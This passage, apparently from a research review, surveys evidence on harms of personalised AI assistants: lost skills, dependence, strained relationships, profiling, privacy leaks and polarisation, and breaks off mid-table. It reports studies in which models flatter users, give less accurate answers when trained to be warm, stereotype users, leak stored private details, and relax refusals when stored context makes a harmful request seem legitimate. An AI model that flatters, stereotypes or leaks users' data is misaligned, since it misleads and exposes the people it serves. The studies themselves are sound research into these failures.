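Relying on a model can also harm people when its answers are correct. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran randomised experiments with 1,222 people. In the first two, participants worked through fraction problems, either alone or with GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers had given GPT-5 the solutions so that it could supply the right answer immediately. They then removed GPT-5 without warning and gave everyone three more problems.

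In the first experiment, people who had used GPT-5 solved 57% of the final problems, compared with 74% for those who had worked alone. Some of this gap may have come from the way the researchers excluded weak participants. They fixed that problem in the second experiment, and the gap was smaller, 71% compared with 77%. The AI group also skipped more problems in both experiments, though the difference in the second could have been due to chance.

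How people used the assistant seems to matter a lot. In the second experiment, those who mainly asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems, those who asked for hints solved 76%, and those who had GPT-5 but ignored it solved 89%. People chose their own approach, so the more determined ones may have asked for less help, although the groups had done about equally well on a test beforehand. The sessions lasted around 15 minutes and nobody earned more for a correct answer. The experiments therefore show that people miss out on practice and some give up sooner, but not that they permanently lose a skill.

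A smaller trial found the same pattern among professionals. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 software developers to complete two tasks with an unfamiliar programming library. Those with an AI assistant were not significantly faster, and they averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those without one, according to InfoQ (2026). Developers who asked the assistant for explanations or concepts averaged between 65% and 86%, depending on their approach, while those who left most of the writing or debugging to it averaged between 24% and 39%. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found in a logic-puzzle experiment that later performance depended more on how much people still reasoned for themselves than on how often they asked for help. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reports that feedback prompting people to reflect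 on their use of an assistant led people to offload less of their thinking to it.

There is much less evidence that experienced people lose skills they already have. The best-known study found that after hospitals introduced AI for colonoscopies, doctors working without it detected growths called adenomas in 22.4% of procedures, down from 28.4%. *Brainrot* (2026), a position paper, takes this as evidence that exposure to AI made the doctors worse. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) treats this result more cautiously, for good reasons. Only 19 doctors took part, the patients seen before and after AI was introduced differed in ways that affect detection, and the number of adenomas found per procedure did not fall significantly.

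Losing a skill isn't always harmful either. Few people need to navigate by the stars now that they have GPS. But the loss matters when someone still needs the skill to check the model's output, as Marta does when an assistant suggests a dose.

### Is "addiction" the right word?

*Brainrot* argues that researchers have overlooked addiction as a risk of AI. Others think that calling it addiction treats ordinary use as an illness. Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026) give the second view some support in *Always Want to Use it for Everything*. They collected written accounts from 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots at least weekly. Of these, 74 described themselves as dependent, yet on average they disagreed with the statements in standard dependence scales, for example that they could not bear to lose access. Only five used chatbots for companionship.

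They meant, more practically, that they turned to a chatbot first for almost everything, used it to save effort, and let it do their coursework, make their decisions or calm them down. Many felt their abilities were fading as a result. One programmer noticed this after starting to spend less time writing code and more time reviewing it. These are impressions, not test results, but they fit the experiments on learning. The users who described themselves as dependent also opened chatbots several times a day, while the others did so several times a week. The two groups did not differ significantly in how long they stayed, so a warning that appears after a long session would miss most of the dependent users.

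These young people probably use "dependent" somewhat loosely, but the scales, which borrow from research on drugs and emotional attachment, probably also partly miss the kind of dependence that a general assistant produces. A scale built around craving and distress will not detect dependence in a student who feels fine but has stopped learning.

The UK trial's results also only partly match the pattern of addiction. With drugs, a larger dose usually means more dependence, but the warmest chatbot produced less attachment than a moderately warm one. People with addictions also continue despite harm, whereas the trial found no harm to health from warm models, only a lack of benefit. Kirk and colleagues suggest that displacement may be a better description, meaning that time with the chatbot replaces something healthier.

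The objection is therefore right about the label for most users, but people can be worse off without having a disorder. For the few who do lose control, the milder language could delay help.

### Applying the sorting rule

Early signs of emotional dependence appeared with chatbots that had no memory, so the harm is not new. The one large experiment that switched memory on and off found no effect on liking or well-being, and mostly none on other outcomes. It did not test a chatbot with memories about a different user, but that control helps to explain an effect of memory, and the experiment found little effect.

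User feedback may be a bigger cause of dependence than stored personal data. People rate warm models highest when they first use them, which is when developers usually collect ratings. Training on those ratings therefore pushes the shared model towards the warm manner that produced attachment. This affects every user, even if the system keeps no profile of them. Personalisation would increase the harm if the system also adjusted its warmth to each user's reactions, but no trial like this one has tested that.

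Personalisation could plausibly worsen over-reliance, but no one has measured whether it does. People have less reason to check a mistake that matches what they already believe, and an assistant's memory of the user makes such mistakes more common. None of the studies of skill loss compared assistants with and without a user profile, and personalisation could either increase or reduce the loss. A system that has stored "Prefers short answers without calculations" will keep giving Marta results without the working, while one that tracked what she had learned could give her a hint and let her finish the sum.

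## Human-like models and their effect on human relationships

A chatbot can affect someone's relationships without making them dependent on it, for instance by changing how they handle an argument or what they expect from friends. Part of this influence may come from anthropomorphism, because people who attribute feelings and intentions to a system tend to treat it like a person.

### Cues that make a chatbot seem human

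An assistant can seem like a person with or without personalisation. Suppose Marta tells her assistant that she is dreading a night shift. It might reply "I hate nights too", which it could say to any user. It might instead ask whether she is still on the ward she complained about in March, which depends on personalisation because the assistant needs a memory of her.

| Cue | Does it need data about this user? |
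|---|---|
| Jokes, professed feelings, a human-sounding voice | No |
| Sympathy and agreement | Only the current message |
| Mirroring the user's style | Only the current conversation, though a profile lets the model start in that style |
| Recalling earlier conversations | Yes |
| A name or personality that the user has chosen | Yes |

Friendships usually deepen as two people take turns confiding in each other, and a chatbot can imitate its side of this by professing feelings. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, summarises two earlier studies of the process. In one, which used a film-recommendation chatbot, disclosure and reciprocity affected users' satisfaction, partly through trust and enjoyment. The other followed 25 chatbot users for 12 weeks and found that most of the relationships formed gradually, although people differed a lot in how much they confided.

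Memory should help this process, since the user doesn't have to start again each time. But in the UK trial of warm and cold chatbots, memory made a chatbot seem only slightly more like a friend, and a warm manner had a much larger effect.

### Three weeks with Replika

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) suggests that chatbots affect human relationships through anthropomorphism. If people think a chatbot has experiences, they use the same mental habits with it as with other people, so what happens in one setting influences the other.

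One study assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for three weeks either talking to Replika, a popular companion chatbot, or playing word games. Among the 155 who finished, the two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or social health. The Replika group reported a stronger wish for company after one and two weeks, but not at the end.

Within the Replika group, people who had wanted company more at the start anthropomorphised the chatbot more (a rank correlation of 0.40), while lonelier people did not (0.03). Those who anthropomorphised it more also said it had affected their relationships with family and friends more (0.52), mostly for the better. Their scores on a separate measure of social health showed no such pattern, so they may simply have been more enthusiastic about the chatbot.

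Guingrich and Graziano interpret these results as a causal chain in which wanting company leads to anthropomorphism, which leads to social effects. The trial can't establish this because it did not randomise how human the chatbot seemed. The link between anthropomorphism and social effects also appeared, more weakly (0.33), among people who played word games, some of whom attributed mental states to the puzzles. It may just reflect a tendency to give high ratings across questionnaires.

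The lack of an overall effect is not very reassuring either, because the trial had fewer than 80 people in each group and could reliably detect only differences of about 0.45 standard deviations or more. The social effects in larger trials have been less than half that size.

### Advice about other people

People often ask chatbots about their conflicts with others, and a model that takes their side may make those conflicts harder to resolve. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., 2026) tested this in three experiments with 2,405 people. In one, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a model that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done.

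On seven-point scales, people whose model endorsed their actions felt 1.04 points more in the right and were 0.49 points less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. In letters to the other person in a conflict, half of the participants who had received sycophantic answers apologised or admitted fault, compared with three quarters of the others. One possible reason is that the sycophantic answers mentioned the other person and their point of view less often.

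Another of the experiments varied the style of the answers separately from whether they agreed with the user. Whether an answer was warm and informal or machine-like made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. In a third experiment, it made no difference whether people believed the answer came from an AI or a human. Removing a model's jokes and professed feelings but leaving its agreement would therefore probably not solve this problem.

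Participants also trusted the sycophantic models more and were about 13% more inclined to return to them. They often described these models as objective or fair, although the models were only repeating the participants' own views.

The experiments had no neutral model, so the difference could come from endorsement making people stubborn, disapproval making them contrite, or both. Cheng and colleagues explain that people tended to read neutral answers as approval. That is a reasonable reason to leave out a neutral model, but it does not show which effect caused the difference.

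### Feeling understood by a machine

In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) compared a sycophantic model with a neutral one. They ran five studies with 3,075 people in the United States, and every study used the same version of GPT-4o. They prompted the sycophantic model to support the user's views, and used a second pass to remove any validating language from the neutral model's answers.

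In the first study, 228 people reported what kinds of support they wanted. They valued emotional support and recognition of their strengths much more from people close to them than from AI, but had no clear preference about where they got information. In the second study, 391 people discussed a personal problem with one of the two models. The sycophantic model scored higher on emotional support and recognition, the two things people mainly wanted from friends and family, but no higher on information.

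In the third study, 592 people imagined discussing the same problem afterwards with a friend, relative or partner. Those who had used the sycophantic model expected to need slightly more effort to make that person understand them (0.18 standard deviations). They also felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough (0.26).

The fourth study was a three-week trial in which researchers assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging model, or to no model. Those with a model had 12 conversations with it about personal matters, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

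| Outcome | Sycophantic compared with neutral model |
|---|---|
| Satisfaction with real social contact, out of 7 | 5.51 compared with 5.70 |
| Time spent with other people | No significant difference |
| How much better other people understood them than the AI did | 0.13 points compared with 0.56 |
| Preference for close friends and family over AI for advice | 0.37 points smaller |
| Feeling understood by other people | No significant difference |
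| Intellectual humility | No significant difference |

People with the sycophantic model saw their friends and family as much as before but enjoyed it slightly less, by 0.19 points. If we picked one person at random from each group, the one with the sycophantic model would be less satisfied about 56% of the time. The effect was not concentrated in people with weak social ties, so it could still add up across hundreds of millions of users.

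Ibrahim and colleagues think the model raised the standard by which people judged their friends. Participants felt no less understood by other people than before, but they had come to feel almost as well understood by the AI. This narrower gap statistically accounted for 41% of the difference in satisfaction, but the researchers did not manipulate the gap itself, so the evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the effect.

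In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, they found that one conversation with the sycophantic model did not make people blame the person they had argued with more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a conversation with the neutral model did. Cheng and colleagues measured different outcomes, but this result suggests that part of the effect they found may have come from the disapproving model.

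The trial mainly compared the sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one. People without a chatbot did not take the weekly surveys about social satisfaction, so it is hard to rule out that the neutral chatbot raised satisfaction rather than the sycophantic one lowering it. The conversations were also about situations in which the user might be making a mistake, where agreement is likely to matter most.

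The researchers reset the chat history after every conversation, which is the most important detail for personalisation. It means that the loss of satisfaction does not require memory of earlier sessions. Even without that memory, people felt increasingly understood over the three weeks.

### What people choose when they have a choice

In the fifth study, 500 people had a short conversation with each of three unlabelled models and picked the one they wanted to continue with. The sycophantic model was the choice of 54.6%, compared with about a third expected by chance. The people who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but were no more likely than others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

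Letting users choose a personality is therefore weak protection against sycophancy. A system that learned each user's preference from such choices would give the sycophantic version to just over half of these people, though not to the other 45%.

### Warmth can make answers less accurate

A warm manner can also affect the quality of the advice people get. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) took 3,667 chatbot answers from real conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite them in a warmer style without changing their content. They then trained five models on the rewritten answers and tested them on factual and medical questions and on conspiracy theories.

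The warm models gave wrong answers more often, by 7.43 percentage points on average. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad and 11 points when the user stated a mistaken belief. Most of the models did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so they had not simply become less capable. When three of the models were trained on cold answers instead, the changes in their error rates ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall, so the training process itself probably did not cause the warm models' extra errors.

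Prompting a model to be warm had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect. Commercial developers may use training methods that avoid the problem, and people may rarely mention their feelings in the same message as a factual question.

The user's message in these tests expressed sadness, so the models needed no stored data to respond to it. A personalised assistant could also be influenced by sadness from earlier conversations. If Marta's assistant has stored that she has been low since the spring, that note may be in the prompt when she asks about a medicine's side effects. Whether a stored note has the same effect as a sad message is unknown, but the earlier experiments on profiles give some reason to expect it.

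### A year on Character.AI

Trials of three or four weeks may end before people's social lives change. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI, a service on which people talk to invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them (37.1%) again about a year later. The rest were lost mainly because 59.5% of the original participants had stopped using the recruitment website. Those who returned had started with lower well-being and less intensive chatbot use than those who did not. The researchers adjusted for these differences but could not adjust for unmeasured ones.

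A year later, people who had used the chatbots more intensively at the start confided in them more and used them more for companionship. Confiding more at the start did not predict heavier use later. This is some evidence against the idea that confiding deepens the attachment, and confiding may be more a result of frequent use than a cause of it.

Heavier users at the second survey also spent less time with other people in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being. In standard deviations, the estimated effect through lost contact is the product of the two links:

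−0.17 × 0.14 ≈ −0.02.

By this estimate, someone whose use was one standard deviation above average would have well-being only about 0.02 standard deviations lower because of reduced contact. The direction of cause is also uncertain, because the researchers measured time with other people only in the second survey. Chatbot use may have replaced time with friends, or people who saw less of their friends may have turned to chatbots. The three-week trial, which assigned people to models at random, found no change in time spent with others. Displacement could take longer than three weeks to appear, but this survey is not strong evidence that it does.

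### A well-being app with social benefits

Human-like design need not harm relationships. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (Cachia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examines Flourish, an app whose chatbot, Sunnie, has a long-term memory and adapts its tone and suggestions to the user's mood and goals. It also recommends activities that involve other people, such as complimenting someone.

The researchers randomly assigned 486 students at three American institutions to use the app at least twice a week or to join a waiting list. Over six weeks, loneliness fell faster among the students with the app, and their sense of belonging rose. The app had no significant effect on depression, anxiety or stress.

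The gains were small, and the evidence for most of the significant results was only moderately strong (p-values between 0.02 and 0.05). Students on the waiting list were given nothing to do instead, so some of the benefit could have come from the attention or from expecting to feel better. Two of the researchers work for the company that makes the app, and a third advises it and owns shares.

Even so, the only one of these trials to find clear social gains tested a heavily personalised product. The trial did not compare versions of the app with and without memory, so we can't tell whether memory contributed to the gains. Cachia and colleagues suspect that the activities with other people helped. If so, the activities a chatbot encourages may matter more than how human it seems or how much it knows about its users.

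### Does personalisation make these effects worse?

Under the sorting rule, the harm to relationships is not new, because people became less satisfied with their social contact after using a model that had no data about them. Personalisation probably amplifies the harm indirectly, since profiles and memories make most models more sycophantic. Ibrahim and colleagues also suggest that a system with access to someone's past chats and emails could make them feel understood without flattery, which might have the same effect on how they see their friends.

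No study has directly tested either route. A researcher could repeat the three-week trial but give the neutral model the user's own history, a stranger's history or no history. The UK trial came closest to this design. It found no effect of memory on social health, but it did not measure whether participants came to see their own friends as less understanding.

### When a familiar chatbot changes or disappears

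A company can also hurt users by changing a chatbot they are attached to. In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. Replika then removed erotic roleplay for users everywhere. Chatbots that had joined in now answered "let's change the subject". Users described heartbreak and rejection, and moderators of a Reddit forum posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. In March the company let people who had joined before February restore the old version.

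In *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024) compared forum posts from before and after the update and found signs of mourning and worse mental health. They attribute this to identity discontinuity, the feeling that the companion is no longer the same individual. In a separate survey of 101 active users, respondents said they felt closer to their Replika than to their best human friend. They came from Reddit forums about Replika, so they were probably more attached than most users.

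The same thing happened with ChatGPT, a general assistant, when OpenAI removed GPT-4o at the launch of GPT-5 in August 2025. OpenAI brought the model back after protests, then retired it in February 2026 with about two weeks' notice. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) quotes a Japanese user who had lost "a friend of my heart" and cried all morning. According to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), other users called the newer models "cold" and "robotic".

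Users protested out of grief, but also for practical reasons. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) found signs of emotional attachment in 402 of 1,482 posts, or 27%. Other users objected because they had spent months learning how to get good work out of the model. Wu's larger collection of 61,846 posts contained both kinds of reason, along with complaints about how OpenAI had made the decision. Everyone in these samples had joined the campaign or the discussion around it, so the posts do not show how many users were upset.

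Users' attachment to a model can also make it harder to withdraw if it is unsafe. Some qualities users missed in GPT-4o may have been close to the flattery that led OpenAI to reverse its April 2025 update.

### Is losing a personalised partner a new harm?

A user can lose either an assistant's familiar manner or its memories of them. If the company behind Marta's assistant replaces the model but keeps her stored memories, the new assistant can still refer to her sister and her night shifts, but it talks about them in an unfamiliar way. If the company keeps the model but deletes the memories, the assistant sounds the same but no longer has any information about her.

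The first loss can happen without personalisation. OpenAI withdrew a model shared by all its users, and Replika removed a feature for everyone, although many Replika users had shaped their own companion. People have long been upset when a company changes something they love, as when Coca-Cola introduced New Coke.

The second loss, that of a shared history, is also an old harm if we define a harm by what happens to the person, because people already grieve for lost letters and for friends who no longer recognise them. It is still a better candidate for a new harm than the first, since a company can only delete a history that it has stored. Personalisation amplifies the harm by giving people more to lose. In a study that Wu cites, users of Soulmate AI, a companion app that shut down, described the loss as anything from a technical deletion to a death. This loss may also be harder to undo, because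 a company can't restore a history it has permanently deleted, whereas Replika and OpenAI could bring back what they had removed.

We don't know whether users are more upset when a chatbot's personality changes or when it loses its memories of them. De Freitas and colleagues cite research in which people saw a change in someone's moral character or personality as a bigger break in identity than a loss of memories. If that also applies to chatbots, replacing the model would upset users more than deleting their data. Researchers could test this by giving people a chatbot for several weeks and then changing its manner, its memory, both or neither. They would need to prepare participants for the change and offer to reverse it.

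## Profiling, stereotyping and loss of privacy

The history a chatbot builds up with users can harm them if it contains wrong conclusions about them or reaches people they would not have told. Some guesswork is hard to avoid because users state only part of what is relevant to an answer, and the system has to infer the rest.

### From a remark to a changed answer

Suppose Marta has a fever for the second time in a month and asks her AI assistant to help her write to her manager. Some months later, she asks whether to apply for a job running a ward, and the assistant suggests a less demanding job.

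| Step | In Marta's case | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Remark | "I've got a fever again" | The remark may be a joke, or about someone else |
| Inferred trait | She has a long-term illness | The inference may be false, or a stereotype may fill a gap in the evidence |
| Stored entry | "Has a chronic health condition" | The entry may remain after it has stopped being true |
| Changed answer | Advice to avoid a demanding job | The system may use the entry where it does not belong, such as in a message to a recruiter |

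*When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between the facts a system extracts from someone's messages and the inferences it draws beyond them. For example, if a user says she has a fever, the fever is an extracted fact, but any illness the system attributes to her is an inference.

Most of the entries that ChatGPT saved under its older memory system were faithful to what users had written. Dash and colleagues used GPT-4o to compare the entries with users' messages. It classified 77% as restating or paraphrasing the user and 14% as following logically from the messages. The other 9% had weak support or none, though some of these may have come from uploaded files that GPT-4o did not have access to. One user asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT recorded that the user liked Nirvana. About half of the entries (52%) described a state of mind,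 usually a wish or goal but sometimes something more intimate, such as a fear of failure.

A wrong entry in a system's memory can do more damage than a wrong answer because the system keeps using it. *Learning to Remember* (2026) warns that a fact a model invents can become a persistent false belief once the system stores it.

### What ordinary chat reveals

A language model can infer personal traits that users haven't stated. For *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) collected the full ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They removed messages in which people stated traits such as their age, gender or religion, then asked Llama-3.3-70B to infer each person's country, gender and age bracket. Its F1 scores, which range from 0 to 1 and penalise both missed cases and false ones, were 0.86 for country,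 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age. The first 5% of a person's history was usually enough to infer country and gender.

The model's mistakes followed stereotypes. It associated technical topics with men, fluent English with Americans and contemporary interests with young people. It classified half of the women as men, got the country wrong for about half of the Pakistani users, and did not correctly identify anyone aged 45 or over. People who fit a stereotype therefore lose privacy, while those who don't may get answers meant for someone else.

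A single conversation can also reveal a lot about a user. In the most extreme case in *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026), a model correctly inferred 15 of 21 personal attributes from one exchange.

These studies asked models to guess, so they show what a model can infer, not what an assistant infers unprompted. *Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025) looked for unprompted guesses in the internal calculations of three small open models. The researchers simulated users who stated their gender and then discussed hobbies, food or drinks stereotypically associated with another gender. All three models shifted towards the stereotype in at least some cases, despite the stated gender. The researchers could counter this by steering the models' internal calculations towards the stated identity, which an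 ordinary user cannot do.

### Essentialism

Kirk and colleagues warn that essentialist profiling, which treats a person as a fixed instance of a category, could take away people's freedom to define their own identity.

Stereotyping differs from bias reinforcement, in which the model strengthens a view the user already holds. If Marta says that nurses make poor managers and her assistant agrees, it reinforces her bias. If the assistant assumes she wants shorter hours because she is a woman, it stereotypes her, and she may never have wanted them. The assistant can make this second mistake even when it has her gender right, so more accurate data about her gender would not prevent it.

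### The same question, two answers

Suppose Clara and Daniel have identical qualifications and ask an assistant how to negotiate the same job offer. Neither mentions a family or a preference about working hours. In *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026) tested cases like this with 86,000 queries. In 80,000 of them, only the candidate's first name and pronouns indicated gender.

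All four models tested recommended higher salaries for men than for women. The average gap was $5,820, but it was $15,915 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and $1,594 for Llama 3.3 70B. The models also ranked 25 things the candidate could negotiate. The odds that they gave remote work a higher priority were 2.32 times as high for women as for men, and the odds for parental leave were 2.26 times as high. They ranked share options, relocation assistance and severance pay higher for men.

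The researchers asked 500 American adults how strongly they associated each item with a traditional breadwinner or caregiver. The items the models favoured for women were mostly those people associated with caregivers, and the strengths of the two associations had a rank correlation of 0.71. Clara would therefore get advice suited to a stereotypical mother, and Daniel to a stereotypical breadwinner. Either answer could seem sensible on its own. The study did not test whether people follow such advice, and its larger experiment used only stereotypically White names.

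The gap may also depend on how the model learns who the user is. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) sent three models 14.8 million requests for health, salary and legal advice in which the right answer never depended on race or gender. They indicated the user's identity through a first name, a dialect, an earlier conversation or an explicit label such as "User is a Black male".

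Dialect and explicit labels often produced an average difference between Black and White users, while names and earlier conversations produced little or none. In GPT-5.2's legal advice, even the direction of the difference depended on the cue. An audit that uses only names could therefore miss unequal treatment that appears once an assistant has stored a user's race. Similarly, Born and colleagues' figures may not apply to an assistant that learns a user's gender in another way.

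Stored profiles can also make a model less accurate. In *The Personalization Trap* (2025), adding a user profile significantly changed the performance of 11 of 15 models on tests of emotional understanding, and nearly all of those 11 got worse. Profiles of disadvantaged people changed more of the models' answers.

### Facts in the wrong setting

Correct information can still cause harm if it reaches the wrong person. A doctor needs to know about a patient's blood pressure, but the patient's landlord doesn't. The theory of contextual integrity defines privacy as a flow of information that fits the norms of the setting.

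In *CIMemories*, Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues (2025) gave models stored details about ten invented people, an average of 147 each. The models then wrote messages to recipients such as financial advisers and landlords. GPT-5 had revealed 0.1% of the details inappropriately after one task and 9.6% after 40. When the researchers ran each task five times, the figure reached 25.1%.

These figures count a detail as leaked if it appears even once in the wrong setting, so they grow with use. If each message has an independent chance p of revealing a particular detail, the chance of at least one leak in n messages is

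1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each message has a 1% chance of leaking a detail, the detail has a 33% chance of leaking within 40 messages. An assistant that seems to keep details private on any one day could still reveal a lot over a year.

Models that leaked fewer details were often less useful. GPT-4o leaked the fewest (14.8% over five runs) but included only 43.9% of the details that recipients needed. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) found that training a model to be more helpful can make it leak more, for instance by mentioning an inheritance dispute in a visa application.

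Newer models rarely state a user's secret outright when told to protect privacy, but they often hint at it. In *InferPriv*, Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026) had five models answer routine messages about travel, meals and meetings for users whose stored data suggested a health condition, a religion or money trouble. A separate model read only the reply and tried to guess the secret. From its rate of correct guesses, they subtracted the rate for replies written without the sensitive data.

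| Model, told to protect privacy | Named the secret | Secret among the reader's top three guesses |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 0.0% | 25.2% |
| Sonnet-5.5 | 0.9% | 16.2% |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 0.0% | 16.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 2.9% | 27.4% |
| Muse-Spark-1.3 | 14.7% | 37.4% |

Each model attempted every task five times, and a task counted as a leak if even one reply was revealing. In one example, the assistant asked a hotel for a fridge for medical supplies and a low-sugar breakfast, which suggests diabetes. It could have asked whether the room had a fridge without mentioning medical supplies. A filter for the word "diabetes" would miss this reply.

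### Can users see, correct and delete the data?

Article 4 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. This should include inferences as well as facts the person stated. Article 9 prohibits processing data that reveal health, religion, political opinions and certain other traits unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. Under Articles 15 to 17, people can demand a copy of their data, have errors corrected and, in certain circumstances, have the data erased.

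ChatGPT has stored sensitive data in its memory, although OpenAI's policy was that it should not do so unless the user asked. Dash and colleagues found personal data as the GDPR defines it in 28% of memory entries, and the more sensitive kind covered by Article 9 in 7%. Of the participants, 54% had at least one entry containing Article 9 data. These figures are approximate because GPT-4o labelled the entries, and its labels matched those of human annotators only 74% of the time. Storing an entry about someone's health is not necessarily illegal, because an exception may apply.

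*FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026) tested how much control users have in practice. Between June and July 2026, the researchers created accounts for two invented people on five assistants and mentioned 83 kinds of personal detail in ordinary conversation, without asking the assistants to remember anything. They then deleted the chats but kept the saved memory, and compared the memory page with the assistants' answers to specific questions. Finally, they deleted the saved memory too, waited 48 hours and asked again.

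| Assistant | Details shown on the memory page | Details revealed at least once by specific questions | Share of answers revealing a detail, with saved memory | The same share after full deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 39.8% | 71.1% | 35.0% | 26.7% |
| Copilot | 0% | 34.9% | 24.8% | 23.8% |
| Gemini | 0% | 30.1% | 10.3% | 0.0% |
| Claude | 25.3% | 25.3% | 10.1% | 0.6% |
| Replika | 38.6% | 48.2% | About 26% | 13.4% |

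Deletion worked almost completely for Claude and Gemini but made little difference for Copilot. After deletion, ChatGPT still revealed details such as a chronic bowel disease and drug use. Some systems may need more than 48 hours to remove data. The researchers also used free accounts, and companies may offer paying users better tools for viewing memory. Even so, the memory page was unreliable for the people in this test, who could not ask the companies to correct entries that the page did not show.

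Deleting one message may not remove a fact about the user, because other messages can refer to it indirectly (*Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind*, 2026). The problem is harder if a company has trained a model on the data. Jarin and colleagues quote draft guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, which says that correcting or erasing the data may then require retraining or deleting the model.

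Users don't necessarily object to a chatbot making inferences about them. When Monteiro and colleagues showed 18 regular ChatGPT users a total of 215 inferences drawn from their own chats, the users were more curious than distressed. They disliked inferences that misrepresented them or that they thought the system didn't need. They were much less comfortable with advertisers using the inferences than with the chatbot company using them. In this small group, some users wanted to correct false inferences, while others accepted true ones but wanted to limit who could use them.

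### When a profile prevents harm

An assistant can also harm people by knowing too little about them. For example, a dose of ibuprofen that is safe for most adults can be dangerous for someone with kidney disease. *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (2025) introduces the term "user-specific safety" for the idea that whether advice is safe can depend on who asked for it.

Background information about the user can make a model's responses much safer. Researchers tested six leading models on 14,000 scenarios in seven sensitive domains, with and without this information. Including it raised safety scores by 43.2% on average. This is a strong argument against withholding all personal data from a model that gives advice on health or personal crises.

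Personal details can make a model's answers safer, but this is a weaker argument for permanent profiles, because the model can ask for the details instead. The same researchers built a system that asks the user for the most relevant details before answering. The system raised safety scores by up to 31.6% and needed as few as 2.7 questions on average. Asking gives the model current information and lets the user decline. However, someone in a crisis may not answer, and a stored profile could then help.

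Personal context can also weaken a model's safeguards. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) describes how a model may mistake a harmful request for a legitimate one because the request seems to fit the user's life. For example, a model may be less likely to refuse a request for a dangerous recipe if it has stored that the user works in a laboratory.

### Which of these harms are new?

Companies collected personal data and inferred traits from it long before chatbots. One retailer, for example, detected a customer's pregnancy. Chats give companies another source of data. Zaman and Garimella compared the ChatGPT, Google Search and YouTube histories of 212 people in India. Searches revealed more about religion and income, while chats revealed more about age, education and voting preference. Profiling from intimate conversation therefore seems to amplify an existing harm rather than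 create a new one, though people may tell a chatbot things they would never type into a search engine.

Memory also makes leaks worse, because an assistant can then reveal things the user mentioned months ago for another purpose, as well as what they provided for the current task.

Unequal treatment is the risk that is most plausibly new, because a model that gave everyone the same answer to the same question could not give Clara and Daniel different advice. Human advisers have long made the same distinction, so the risk is new only in comparison with an unpersonalised model. Turning memory off would not remove it, since a name in the question was enough to change the advice. Clara is unlikely to discover the difference, because she would have to see Daniel's answer as well as her own.

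## Polarisation and the loss of common ground

Two voters who ask an assistant the same political question may, like Clara and Daniel, get different answers without knowing it. The consequences can affect more than one job offer, because people who disagree about politics still have to make decisions together. Kirk and colleagues list this risk as polarisation, but the word can mean several things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

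### Extreme views, distant groups and missing facts

A person becomes more extreme by moving further from the middle of a scale, but groups polarise only if the distance between them grows. If everyone in a country moved two points to the right on tax, right-wing voters would become more extreme while the gap between left and right stayed the same. Groups can also come to dislike each other more, which political scientists call affective polarisation, without disagreeing more about policy.

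People can also lose common ground without any of these changes, for example when assistants give each side of a policy dispute different but accurate facts.

The usual argument is that an assistant learns a user's politics and adjusts its answers to suit them, which makes the user more extreme or more certain. People on opposite sides would then move apart until they could not agree on basic facts. Gârbacea thinks this could happen faster than with recommender systems, because a personalised model analyses and summarises information for people as well as choosing it.

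### A model of uniformity and division

A simple model shows when private answers would bring people's opinions closer together or push them further apart. Let x be a person's opinion, with zero as the population average. After a conversation, their opinion moves a fraction a of the way from x towards the assistant's answer.

If the assistant gives everyone the same answer s, a person's new opinion is (1 − a)x + as. The second term is the same for everyone, so it moves the average without affecting the spread. The variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, shrinks to (1 − a)² times its original value.

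If the assistant instead exaggerates each person's own view by a fraction b, its answer is (1 + b)x. The new opinion is

x + a[(1 + b)x − x] = (1 + ab)x,

and the variance grows by a factor of (1 + ab)². A negative b describes an answer that takes the user's side but more moderately. With a = 0.1, one conversation has these effects:

| Answer each person receives | Variance afterwards, as a multiple of the original |
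|---|---|
| The same answer for everyone | 0.81 |
| Their own view at half strength (b = −0.5) | 0.90 |
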